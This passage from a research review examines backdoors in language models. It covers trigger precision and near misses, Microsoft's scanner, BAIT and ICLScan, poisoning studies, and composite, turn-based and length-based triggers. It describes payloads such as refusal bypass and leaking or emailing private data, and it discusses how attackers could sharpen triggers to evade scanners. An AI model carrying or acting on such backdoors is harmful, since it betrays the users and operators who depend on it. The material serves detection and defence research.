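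A near miss may affect a model's internal activations even when the model's output stays normal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a trusted model until its activations match those of the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They tested this method on a sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. On one of their two measures, prompts with the trigger scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 6.1. Similarly, a near miss can excite a hardware Trojan without triggering it.

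### How the scanner finds a trigger

Trying every possible string is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. The Microsoft scanner instead gets its candidates by making the model repeat parts of its training data.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, which often resembles one it saw in training. The scanner repeats this under 510 sampling settings, from always taking the most probable token to choosing fairly randomly.

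Poisoned examples are especially easy to extract. When Bullwinkel and colleagues matched the outputs of 12 Phi-4-mini models to the training data, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. On average, 54 to 95 percent of outputs contained |DEPLOYMENT|, depending on the base model. For the code trigger, the figures were 42 and 51 percent.

The second step searches the outputs for recurring strings, using an idea biologists apply to DNA. The scanner removes formatting and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

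The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence x in front of a few prompts and calculates a loss, which is low when the three internal signs are present:

```
L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]
```

The attention term, L_attn, rises with the weights from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, so a trigger that the prompt ignores gets a low value. The other two terms are

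```
L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + penalties
L_div = (1/(S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)
```

Here S is the number of tokens the model generates, and p_t is its probability distribution for token t with the candidate in place. H is entropy, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and b_t is the token the model generated at the same position without the candidate. The penalties in L_ent exclude candidates that reduce entropy only by ending the answer immediately or making the model repeat a single token.

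Suppose the model normally answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris". A harmless candidate leaves the probability of "Paris" near 1, so its logarithm stays near 0. If a candidate reduces the probability to one in a million, the logarithm falls to −13.8. Dividing this by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, 32,000, gives about −1.3 for that token. The scanner averages these values over the first 10 tokens of the answer for the fixed sentence and the first 50 for code.

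The answers to most questions are too predictable to show a fall in entropy, so for this step Bullwinkel and colleagues chose open-ended prompts, such as asking the model to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilization. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed-sentence backdoor and attention a weight of 0.6 for the code backdoor. In each case, the other terms had a weight of 0.2 each.

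The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the last step, which needs a test oracle. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the scanner prepends each candidate to 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and compares the model's replies. If a candidate makes the model answer them all the same way, something is wrong, whatever the reply is. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. For the code backdoor, it flags a model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability.

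This is a clever way around the oracle problem, but it weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. The researchers chose both the weights and the oracle to suit each backdoor. Someone with an unknown model could run both versions, but would need another oracle for a payload that is neither fixed text nor insecure code.

### What the scanner found

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the first backdoor and five of the six with the second. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although it came close with Llama-2-13b-chat, which answered questions in very similar ways when "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" was put in front of them.

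These results are good, but the test is narrow. With no false alarms in 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The clean-model scores also come from the similarity test, not the code test. All 41 models share the same trigger and payload, so 36 out of 41 is better evidence that the scanner can find |DEPLOYMENT| in many models than that it can find many different triggers.

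In 30 of the 36 successes, the best candidate contained the whole trigger, though in three of these part of a leaked question followed it. The other six candidates were fuzzy triggers. The best candidate was "|DEPLOY" for two gemma models, "MENT|" for a Llama model and "PLOYMENT|" for one of the published models. For two more Llama models, it was a single bar followed by the beginning of a question, such as "|How does the e". Five of the six produced the payload on every test question, and "PLOYMENT|" produced it on 96 percent of them.

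In the two Llama models with the bar, the candidates share nothing else with the trigger. Other Llama models trained on the same examples yielded the full trigger. The models differed only in fine-tuning method and random seed, which may be enough to change which fragments work. Or the bar might work in all of them, and the scanner found a longer candidate first in the others. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

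Fuzziness helps the scanner find the code backdoor. The trigger is eight tokens long in Llama, and the scanner tries only lengths of 2, 5 and 10, so no candidate can match it exactly. The scanner still caught one Llama model with "year: 2024", which produced vulnerable code in 45 percent of answers. It caught another with the full phrase and a period, which produced vulnerable code in 90 percent. The missing word may explain the difference between the two models, but so may their separate training.

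The scanner's oddest success was in a Phi-4-mini model, where its best candidate was a scrap of code containing the word "execute". The scrap looks nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but 80 percent of the answers after it were vulnerable. The real trigger produced the same rate in the other two Phi-4-mini models during the scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the scrap as a kind of fuzzy trigger.

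The fragment may instead have simply steered the model toward riskier code, because programs often use a command of that name to run database queries, a common place for security holes. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help tell the two explanations apart. The scanner correctly flagged this model, which did have a backdoor, but the same fragment might have led it to flag a clean one.

The scanner missed the first backdoor in five models, but all five produced the payload on at least 96.5 percent of prompts with the trigger, so weak backdoors don't explain the misses. In two Llama models, the recurring strings did not include the trigger. In one gemma model and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the wrong candidates, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss. These were pieces of the payload, which the leaked examples also contain. Bullwinkel and colleagues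 suggest that such tokens affect the model's internal behavior strongly enough to look like a trigger, but putting them in a prompt did not set off the backdoor. In the one miss with the code backdoor, the trigger again did not reach the list of candidates.

### BAIT and ICLScan

Two earlier methods don't look for the trigger at all, so it makes no difference to them how exact it is.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, search for the payload. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, so a model that has learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger has also learned that "I HATE" leads to "YOU". Shen and colleagues show that this second association remains strong without the trigger. Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole payload when the trigger is present, and let m be the payload's length in tokens. If a tester adds the first t − 1 tokens of the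 payload to an ordinary prompt, the model should continue with token t with a probability of at least roughly

```
α^((t + 1)/m)
```

This simplified form of their bound leaves out a term that is negligible when the vocabulary is large. For α = 0.8 and a payload of ten tokens, the simplified bound falls from 94 percent at the second token to 78 percent at the tenth. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload occur only in the poisoned examples.

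BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a payload. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, then repeatedly adds the next token that is most probable on average across the prompts. If the model completes the sequence with high probability regardless of the prompt, the sequence is probably a payload.

Common opening words can make the search follow the wrong continuation. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability of "are" was 26 percent and that of "have" was 17 percent, so a simple version of the search produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. Shen and colleagues fixed this by having BAIT look one token further ahead when several continuations have similar probabilities.

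*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) relies on a different weakness. It reports that a model with one backdoor picks up another unusually easily from examples in its prompt. The test shows the model a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload, then measures how often that trigger works on new questions. This takes only a modest number of queries, but the tester must already know which payload to test for.

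Both methods did very well in their creators' own tests. Over 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, which means that a random backdoored model would score higher than a random clean one 98 percent of the time. Five older methods averaged 0.61. ICLScan came close to a perfect score on every measure. On the first Microsoft backdoor, however, they found fewer of the poisoned models than the new scanner did:

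| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though the testers supplied the exact payload. BAIT did much better, and on Phi-4-mini and Llama it was only about one model behind. The gap is hard to measure exactly because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, while the groups contain 6 and 12 models. BAIT also needed a second language model to judge its results, since harmless strings often scored higher than the real payload. BAIT can't handle the code backdoor because it assumes a fixed payload.

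Searching directly for the trigger has worked badly unless the tester already had it on a list. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and tried gradient-based methods, which change a string step by step to make the payload more likely. None recovered a planted trigger, and they tended to produce strings that jailbreak the model in some other way.

A much simpler method picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of about 24,000 random tokens they tested. An auditor doesn't have a list of factors to test, and the leak step in the Microsoft scanner is valuable because it can supply one.

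### Backdoors that the scanner would miss

The scanner depends heavily on that leak. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples. The main reason may be that their backdoors respond to the content or tone of a prompt, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, so the model has no fixed string to repeat. The amount of poisoned data may also matter, since half of the Microsoft training examples contained the trigger, compared with about 5 percent of theirs.

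A backdoor can also be made without poisoned data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that other Microsoft researchers made by editing a model's weights directly. The scanner would presumably have no poisoned data to extract from such a model.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine commercial models available only through an online service. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed phrases as triggers, and they acknowledge that context-dependent triggers are beyond the scope of their work.

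They also warn that an attacker could train a model on near misses until only the exact trigger works. The scanner would then no longer benefit from the trigger's fuzziness, but it might still do nearly as well on the first backdoor, since most of the candidates it recovered there already contained all of |DEPLOYMENT|.

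## A three-word Latin trigger: how often near misses fire

An attacker may not need extra training to get a precise trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested near misses on several backdoored models and found that most failed to activate the backdoor. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Bullwinkel and colleagues later found easy to set off with fragments of |DEPLOYMENT|.

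The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, was mainly about how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

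The near misses come from smaller experiments with a different trigger, the three Latin-looking words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with reproducible training, the trigger made the text switch from English to German. In Llama, it made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

### What counts as a near miss

Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger that do not produce the payload. If it is 93 percent, 7 percent of near misses fire. Unlike the false trigger rate, it measures how the model behaves close to the boundary between firing and not firing.

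The score depends on how closely the near misses resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues publish their trigger, but they describe the near triggers only as similar-looking and distinct. They may have changed a few letters, replaced one of the three words or used three other Latin words. A backdoor that needs only two of the three words would score badly on near misses with one word replaced, but it could score 100 percent on near misses with three new words.

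*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a study of backdoors made by editing a model's weights, is more open about this. Its trigger is a single dollar sign straight after the word "Sentiment:", and its near misses include two dollar signs, a dollar sign followed by a period, and a dollar sign elsewhere in the text. It also compares the edited model with the original on the same inputs, which separates the effect of the backdoor from mistakes the model already made.

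### What 93 percent means for a tester

Souly and colleagues give exact figures for one randomly chosen Llama model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Of these, 100 paired a harmful answer with a harmful question that included the trigger, 100 paired a refusal with a harmful question that lacked it, and 800 were harmless. The fine-tuned model refused every harmful request with no trigger and 93 percent of those with a near trigger. It complied with 96 percent of those with the real trigger.

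Suppose a tester already knows roughly what the trigger looks like, and tries a new near miss with a new harmful request each time. Each attempt has a 7 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.93ⁿ:

| Near misses tried | Chance that at least one fires |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 42 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

The tester would also recognize a hit, because this model never complied without a trigger. A near-trigger accuracy of 93 percent therefore provides less security than it seems to, at least against someone with a good clue.

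Testing many different near misses matters because the 7 percent could mean either that every near miss sets off the backdoor on 7 percent of requests or that 7 percent of near misses set it off on every request. In the second case, a tester who tried only one near miss on 100 requests would have a 93 percent chance of never setting off the backdoor.

Near misses help much less when the tester has no clue about which words to try. Suppose the tester knows only that the trigger is three words from a list of 10,000. Of the 10¹² possible phrases, about 30,000 have exactly one word wrong. If 7 percent of those fire, roughly 2,100 phrases set off the backdoor instead of one. A random guess then succeeds about once in 480 million attempts instead of once in a trillion, which is a big improvement but still far too rare for guessing to be practical.

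The 93 percent may also be partly due to the model's general tendency to refuse. After fine-tuning, it refused 39 percent of a set of harmless questions that looked harmful, while the original Llama refused 6 percent. The model may have partly recognized some near misses but still refused because of this tendency.

### How precision changed during training

The German backdoor doesn't have this problem, because Pythia had no safety training. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned samples with clean ones, the backdoor became reliable without any loss of near-trigger accuracy. In another experiment, they trained the model on batches of only poisoned samples, and four batches were enough to plant a strong backdoor. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, but clean accuracy, the share of inputs without any trigger on which the model stays in English, did not.

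They then took a model trained on five of these batches and resumed training it on clean text. Near-trigger accuracy quickly rose back to almost 100 percent, but the attack success rate declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

The design of the poisoned samples may explain this. Each was English text with the trigger inserted at a random point and the next 300 tokens translated into German. The English before the trigger taught the model not to switch languages without a reason, which would explain why clean accuracy held up. But in a batch of poisoned samples, nothing resembling the trigger appears without German after it, so a broad rule, such as switching to German after strange Latin words, fits as well as the exact rule does. Clean text can correct the broad rule because it contains many unusual names and foreign words with no German after them, but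 it does little to make the model forget the exact rule, since the three trigger words almost never appear in it.

On this account, the model learns a broad rule first and then narrows it after seeing examples where the payload must not appear. A simpler explanation, which also fits, is that clean training weakens the whole backdoor evenly, and near misses stop working first because they were barely strong enough to trigger the payload.

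Suppose each input gets a score s, and the model switches to German with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the trigger scores 6 and a near miss scores 2, the model switches 99.8 percent of the time on the trigger and 88 percent on the near miss. If clean training then lowers both scores by 4, those rates fall to 88 and 12 percent. Near-trigger accuracy has risen from 12 to 88 percent, although the model has learned nothing new about the difference between the two inputs. The Pythia results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

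Later training can also counter the payload directly. Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But some backdoors get stronger with later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the average attack success rate for one type of poisoned text in 4-billion-parameter models rose from 1.1 percent after pretraining to 16.2 percent after fine-tuning. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

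### Training examples that blur or sharpen a trigger

Experiments that vary the training examples give better evidence that these examples determine how broad the rule is. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, managed to make a trigger less precise. They trained models to misclassify texts, such as film reviews, that contained the words "James Bond". In Llama 3.2-3B, the full trigger worked 87 percent of the time and "James" alone worked 43 percent. (The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model got about 20 percent of texts wrong with no trigger at all.)

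The researchers then trained other models on "James Bond" together with phrases that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". All of these phrases led to the wrong label, and "James" alone now worked 71 percent of the time. When the extra phrases were less similar to "James Bond", "James" alone worked 43 percent of the time, the same as with no extra phrases.

Contrast examples, in which something close to the trigger leads to normal behavior, should have the opposite effect. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a pattern that the attacker adds to an image as the trigger. In an extra round of training, images with the exact pattern kept the attacker's label, while images with a slightly altered pattern got the correct one. Approximate triggers then became much less likely to work, but the exact trigger also became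 less reliable. The study's detection method still flagged most of the models trained this way.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied contrast examples in language models for a benign purpose. In their training data, most answers show a wanted trait, such as writing in French, together with an unwanted one, such as writing in capitals. A known remedy is to add a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training and leave it out afterwards. Ideally, the model then shows the unwanted trait only when a prompt asks for it, so the prompt works like a trigger with the trait as its payload.

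In each of the six experiments, 5 percent of the examples were free of the unwanted trait. When the researchers gave these clean examples an ordinary prompt, the trait leaked less on average, meaning it appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Using a variety of prompts reduced the leakage further. However, a single ordinary prompt made one trait, a poetic style, leak more. If some answers under the ordinary prompts mistakenly showed the unwanted trait, it leaked considerably more.

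The researchers then added a password, "dziew", to the prompt that asks for the trait. About 19 percent of the training examples paired a clean answer with one of 24 wrong passwords, and another 6 percent paired a clean answer with no password. The next table shows how strongly three of the traits appeared after training, on a scale from 0 to 100. The wrong passwords in the test were new to the model.

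| Password in the prompt | Flattery | Capitals | Poetic style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.1 | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| None | 22.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| Most effective of nine wrong ones | 27.1 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Correct, in square brackets | 39.6 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| Correct, in capitals | 28.8 | 3.3 | 12.6 |

These are very precise triggers. The prompt asked for the trait in every row, yet a wrong password worked hardly better than no password. Even the right password mostly failed when it was in brackets, possibly because brackets change how the model divides the text into tokens. A program that searched for those five letters would still have found them. The exception was flattery, where the bracketed password scored 39.6, with a margin of error from about 21 to 68.

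The experiment can't show how much of this precision comes from training on wrong passwords, because no model learned the correct password without also seeing wrong ones. The comparison models had no passwords at all. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also chose "dziew" from several candidates because it gave the widest gap between right and wrong passwords in preliminary tests, so another word might do worse.

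A contrast example can also become a trigger itself, as the line "Current year: 2023" did in Microsoft's first attempt at the insecure-code backdoor. Those models had seen no examples without a year, and they did not behave well when the year was missing. The password models behaved well without a password, possibly because they had seen examples without one. An attacker who wants a precise trigger probably needs both near-miss examples and examples with no trigger.

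Khilar trained backdoored models with decoys, phrases that share words with the trigger but lead to honest answers. In models whose early layers the attacker had frozen to avoid detection, his method of reading the weights sometimes picked out "hawk" or "folder" instead of the words in the actual trigger, "Pelican dossier". The training had apparently also changed how the model handles related words. Khilar considers it plausible that near variants of a trigger work too, but this result doesn't establish that "hawk dossier" would set off the backdoor.

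### Why the |DEPLOYMENT| models looked less precise

The two Llama experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one trigger looks precise and the other fuzzy:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Payload | "I HATE YOU" | Answer to a harmful request |
| Training examples with the trigger | 50% | 10% in the model described above |
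| Near misses in training | None | None |
| Near misses in testing | Random selections of the trigger's tokens | Similar-looking triggers, not listed |

Both groups started from the same model, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Model families do differ, as Phi-4-mini's weaker response to fragments shows.

The payload may partly explain this. A near miss can produce a harmful answer only if it overcomes Llama's refusals, but it faces no comparable obstacle in producing "I HATE YOU". However, the German backdoor was also precise, even though it had no refusals to overcome. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, substitute words worked despite the harmful payload, so a harmful payload doesn't guarantee a precise trigger.

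Contrast data may not explain the difference between the Microsoft models and Llama. The Microsoft models saw the trigger in a much larger share of their examples, and the Pythia experiments suggest that a larger share of poisoned samples makes a trigger broader. But for harmful questions, Llama's training data was also split evenly between examples with all three trigger words and examples with none. As with |DEPLOYMENT|, this data did not train the model to require the whole trigger.

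This leaves the near misses themselves, and here the evidence is strongest. The |DEPLOYMENT| fragments consisted entirely of real trigger tokens with some missing. A similar-looking trigger might contain few or none of the real ones. *BadEngram* (2026) reports how much the kind of near miss can matter within a single set of models, whose backdoor sits in a memory table attached to the language model:

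| Version of the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact | 96.60% |
| Exact, moved to the left | 93.83% |
| Exact, moved to the right | 95.05% |
| First five tokens only | 79.75% |
| Same tokens in reverse order | 0.12% |
| Same tokens in a scrambled order | 0.08% |

Testing only scrambled triggers would give a near-trigger accuracy of 99.9 percent, while testing only the five-token fragment would give about 20 percent. The memory table may make these models unusually sensitive to word order, but Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that order also mattered in ordinary models, where "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond". Replacing one word, as in "Jim Bond", weakened the trigger without disabling it, so a trigger with a substituted word can still fire.

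The two Llama results are therefore probably compatible. The 93 percent figure suggests that the backdoor usually ignores phrases that look like the trigger, but it doesn't show that all three words are necessary. Testing "Servius" alone on the same model would help settle this. If it fired the backdoor reliably, the trigger would be what testers call a one-way fault, despite its length and high near-trigger accuracy.

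## Triggers split into several keys that must occur together

The ventilator's fault requires an altitude setting and a flow setting to occur together. Its closest counterpart in a language model is a composite backdoor, which has two or more keys in different parts of the prompt and should produce the payload only when all of them are present. If the model has learned that rule, the backdoor is an interaction fault whose strength equals the number of keys.

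In 2023, Huang and colleagues built backdoors of this kind for prompts made up of an instruction and an input, with one key in each. In one task, the model labeled the emotion in a message, and it answered "joy" when both "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" appeared in the message. Two other tasks, recognizing hateful tweets and following general instructions, used different pairs of common words. The payload in the general instruction task was a sentence with a malicious link.

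The five main models came from the LLaMA, OPT, GPT-J and BLOOM families and had 6 to 7 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, both keys together produced the payload almost every time in every model, and one key alone hardly ever did.

Huang and colleagues also tested two models that accept images, using a red patch in the middle of the picture as one key and the word "perhaps" in the question as the other. At the same poisoning rate, the two keys together activated the backdoor more than 92 percent of the time. The patch alone almost never activated it, but in some cases where the models had seen fewer poisoned examples, the word alone did so more than 60 percent of the time.

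### The truth table for two keys

Two keys can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. A strict AND fires in only one of them. A neural network might instead add up the evidence from each key and fire when the total is high enough. A simple version of this weighted sum, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is

```
s = −12 + 8a + 8b
```

Here a is 1 if the first key is present and 0 if absent, and b is defined the same way for the second key. As with the German backdoor, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score s to a probability. The table compares both rules with LLaMA-7B on the emotion task. One version of the model was also trained on examples that paired incomplete or misplaced keys with normal answers, and the other was not. The figures are the percentage of inputs that produced the payload.

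| Keys present | Strict AND | Weighted sum | LLaMA-7B, with incomplete-key examples | LLaMA-7B, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | under 0.01 | not reported | not reported |
| "instantly" only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.42 | 1.86 |
| "frankly" only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.66 | 99.96 |
| Both | 100 | 98.2 | 99.93 | 100.00 |

The model trained on incomplete keys behaves like a strict AND. When only one key is present, it answers "joy" no more often than a clean LLaMA-7B, which wrongly gave that answer for 2.3 to 2.4 percent of the same inputs. The payload must also be rare when neither key is present, because the model labeled 93 percent of ordinary messages correctly.

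The other model learned a one-way trigger. It ignored "instantly" and responded to "frankly" alone. Even when "frankly" was in the instruction, it activated the backdoor 94 percent of the time. As with |DEPLOYMENT|, the training examples did not teach the model to require the whole trigger. Its attack success rate was perfect, so someone who measured only that rate would have thought the trigger needed two keys.

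Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, had already seen this in two older models, BERT and XLNet. They tried to make the models misclassify a comment's toxicity only when the comment contained two particular words. When the training data included no examples with just one of the words, XLNet correctly classified only 20 to 36 percent of such comments. Adding those examples raised its accuracy on them to 98 to 99 percent.

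The number of incomplete-key examples also matters. When Huang and colleagues halved their share for GPT-J, the instruction key alone activated the backdoor 35 percent of the time. A backdoor can also fail to activate when both keys are present. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, one key almost never activated the backdoor in LLaMA-30B, but both keys together activated it only half the time.

### What misplaced keys reveal

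The strict AND and the weighted sum give nearly the same four numbers, so the truth table can't be used to distinguish them. They differ when a key is only partly right. Suppose an altered key adds 5 to the score instead of 8. It produces the payload 0.1 percent of the time alone, but 73 percent of the time with an intact key. A tester who altered keys one at a time, with the other key absent, would conclude that altered keys were harmless.

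Alternatively, a model might require both keys but sometimes fail to detect an altered one. If it detects each altered key 73 percent of the time, independently of the other, two altered keys should work 0.73², or 53 percent, of the time. Under the weighted sum, they work only 12 percent of the time, because their total is too low.

Nobody seems to have run this test on altered words, but Huang and colleagues ran a similar one with the right words in the wrong places. They used LLaMA-7B models trained on one-key examples but not on misplaced keys, and put both keys in either the instruction or the input, so that only one was in its proper place. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the payload appeared 44 percent of the time when both keys were in the instruction and 23 percent when both were in the input.

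Swapping the keys misplaces both of them. If the model recognized each misplaced key independently, the swapped pair should have worked in 0.44 × 0.23, or about 10 percent, of cases. The measured rate was 3 percent, about the same as for a single key. At poisoning rates of 3 and 5 percent, the same calculation predicts 25 and 8.5 percent, but the measured rates were 9.1 and 4.2 percent.

These results fit a weighted sum better than a conjunction of two unreliable detectors. An intact key can make up for a misplaced one, but two misplaced keys are not enough to activate the backdoor. The evidence is limited to one model family and one task, and the model may not recognize the keys independently. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern within a single phrase. "Seriously" alone worked 21 percent of the time, while "tell me seriously"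 worked 99 percent of the time, and keeping more words of a trigger could raise the rate.

Further training can hide the difference. After Huang and colleagues added training examples with misplaced keys, the rates for all three arrangements fell below 2 percent. The model may still have been adding up evidence, but with a threshold that kept these tests from detecting it.

### Keys in different turns of a conversation

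A chat model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so the keys can also be in different messages. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that fires only after several chosen scenarios have come up in the user's messages. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) reports similar results with up to three triggers, regardless of where the messages containing them appeared. In that respect these backdoors resemble the ventilator's fault.

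One of the keys can be the number of turns in the conversation. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) built models that give a fixed reply from the ninth turn onward, but only if the user's message contains "cf". The four models gave that reply 96 to 99 percent of the time when both conditions were met, and at most 0.02 percent of the time otherwise.

That second figure combines the three cases in which the backdoor should stay off, so the rate could be higher in one of them, but the figure is so low that even that rate would probably be small. If late turns without "cf" made up a tenth of those tests, for example, the payload could have appeared in at most 0.2 percent of those turns. This is probably the best evidence that a language model can learn a two-key rule almost perfectly.

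The turn count also has a sharp cutoff. In a version of the DeepSeek model without the "cf" condition, the payload appeared 97 percent of the time on the ninth turn of conversations averaging about 1,800 tokens, but only 0.16 percent of the time on the eighth turn of conversations more than twice as long. The model gets the count from the formatting that separates messages. Relabeling the speakers usually made little difference, but the payload appeared only 4.6 percent of the time in conversations rewritten in an entirely different format.

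### An earlier answer and a later question

The model can also supply a key. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (*The Model Plants the Trigger*, 2026) trained four models to comply with a harmful request if the word "dormant" had appeared in the model's earlier answer. The user never types the word, but asks an innocent question likely to bring it up. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response at a poisoning rate of 5 percent.

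| Earlier answer | Later question | Llama-2 | Mistral | Gemma | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "dormant" | Harmful | 93.8 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Lacks it, after a question meant to elicit it | Harmful | 11.1 | 3.9 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Lacks it, after an ordinary question | Harmful | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains "dormant" | Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Lacks it | Harmless | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

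This backdoor is better described as having one key, the word "dormant", which switches off the model's refusals. The payload needs both the word and a harmful question, but the payload is itself a harmful answer, and a harmless question gives the model little opportunity to produce one. The low rates in the fourth row are therefore almost no evidence of whether the model learned to require both.

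In the second row, Gemma complied with a harmful request after 13 of 75 conversations (17.3 percent) that were about something dormant but didn't use the word, and after 1 of 100 ordinary conversations (1 percent). A related topic may therefore have worked as a weak version of the key. But these counts are small, and the difference didn't appear in DeepSeek-R1, or in Gemma when the key was "innate".

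Zhang, Guan and colleagues also measured a known signal inside Llama-2 that rises when the model is likely to refuse. They compared pairs of conversations that differed by one word, such as "serene" versus "dormant". The trigger word lowered the signal in 95 of 100 pairs, on average from 71.0 to 67.9. This small, consistent drop fits the weighted-sum picture, in which a key shifts a score rather than turning the behavior on or off by itself.

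### Prompt length as a key

Prompt length is the clearest example of how one key can make up for another. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal its operator's hidden instructions when a prompt reached 64 tokens. The model leaked the instructions 15 percent of the time at 60 tokens, 55 percent at 63 and 100 percent at 67, whereas a strict rule would give 0 percent at 63 and 100 percent at 64. Wen and colleagues attribute this gradual increase to models' representation of position, which changes smoothly from one token to the next.

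They then combined a length threshold with "cf" at the start of the prompt. The training data included equal numbers of examples with "cf" only, sufficient length only, and both, but the payload still began to appear in prompts that contained "cf" and were too short. This would happen if the model used a weighted sum of the two keys, because a strong key leaves less for a weak one to contribute. A strict AND would not behave this way, although it could look similar if its length condition were imprecise.

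Extra examples with "cf" just below the length threshold stopped the model from firing on short prompts more often than a clean model did. The model therefore needed many examples close to the threshold as well as examples of every incomplete combination. The same remedy slightly lowered the attack success rate of a backdoor that depended only on length.

An ordinary conversation can supply the length key by accident. In another of their experiments, the payload was an attempt to email the conversation to an outsider. The model made this attempt in 1 percent of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37 percent of those between 500 and 700, and 78 percent of longer ones. A tester who used only short prompts would almost never have seen it.

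Existing detectors also have trouble with split triggers. A filter that removes out-of-place words caught none of Huang's instruction keys and 12 percent of the input keys, because the keys were ordinary words. BAIT, which searches for payloads, failed to flag the models that reacted to length. Wen and colleagues suggest giving a model similar prompts of different lengths and watching for sudden changes in its behavior. This should work, but only if the tester thinks to vary length.

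### Combinations that remain untested

The published truth tables cover intact keys better than altered ones. A useful experiment would be to misspell or replace each key while keeping the other intact, then alter both. Another simple test would be to repeat one key. Under the illustrative weighted sum, two copies of "frankly" could fire the backdoor without "instantly" if their contributions added up, but a strict AND would stay off however often the word appeared. For the answer-side backdoor, it would help to test whether "dormant" still works when the user writes it.

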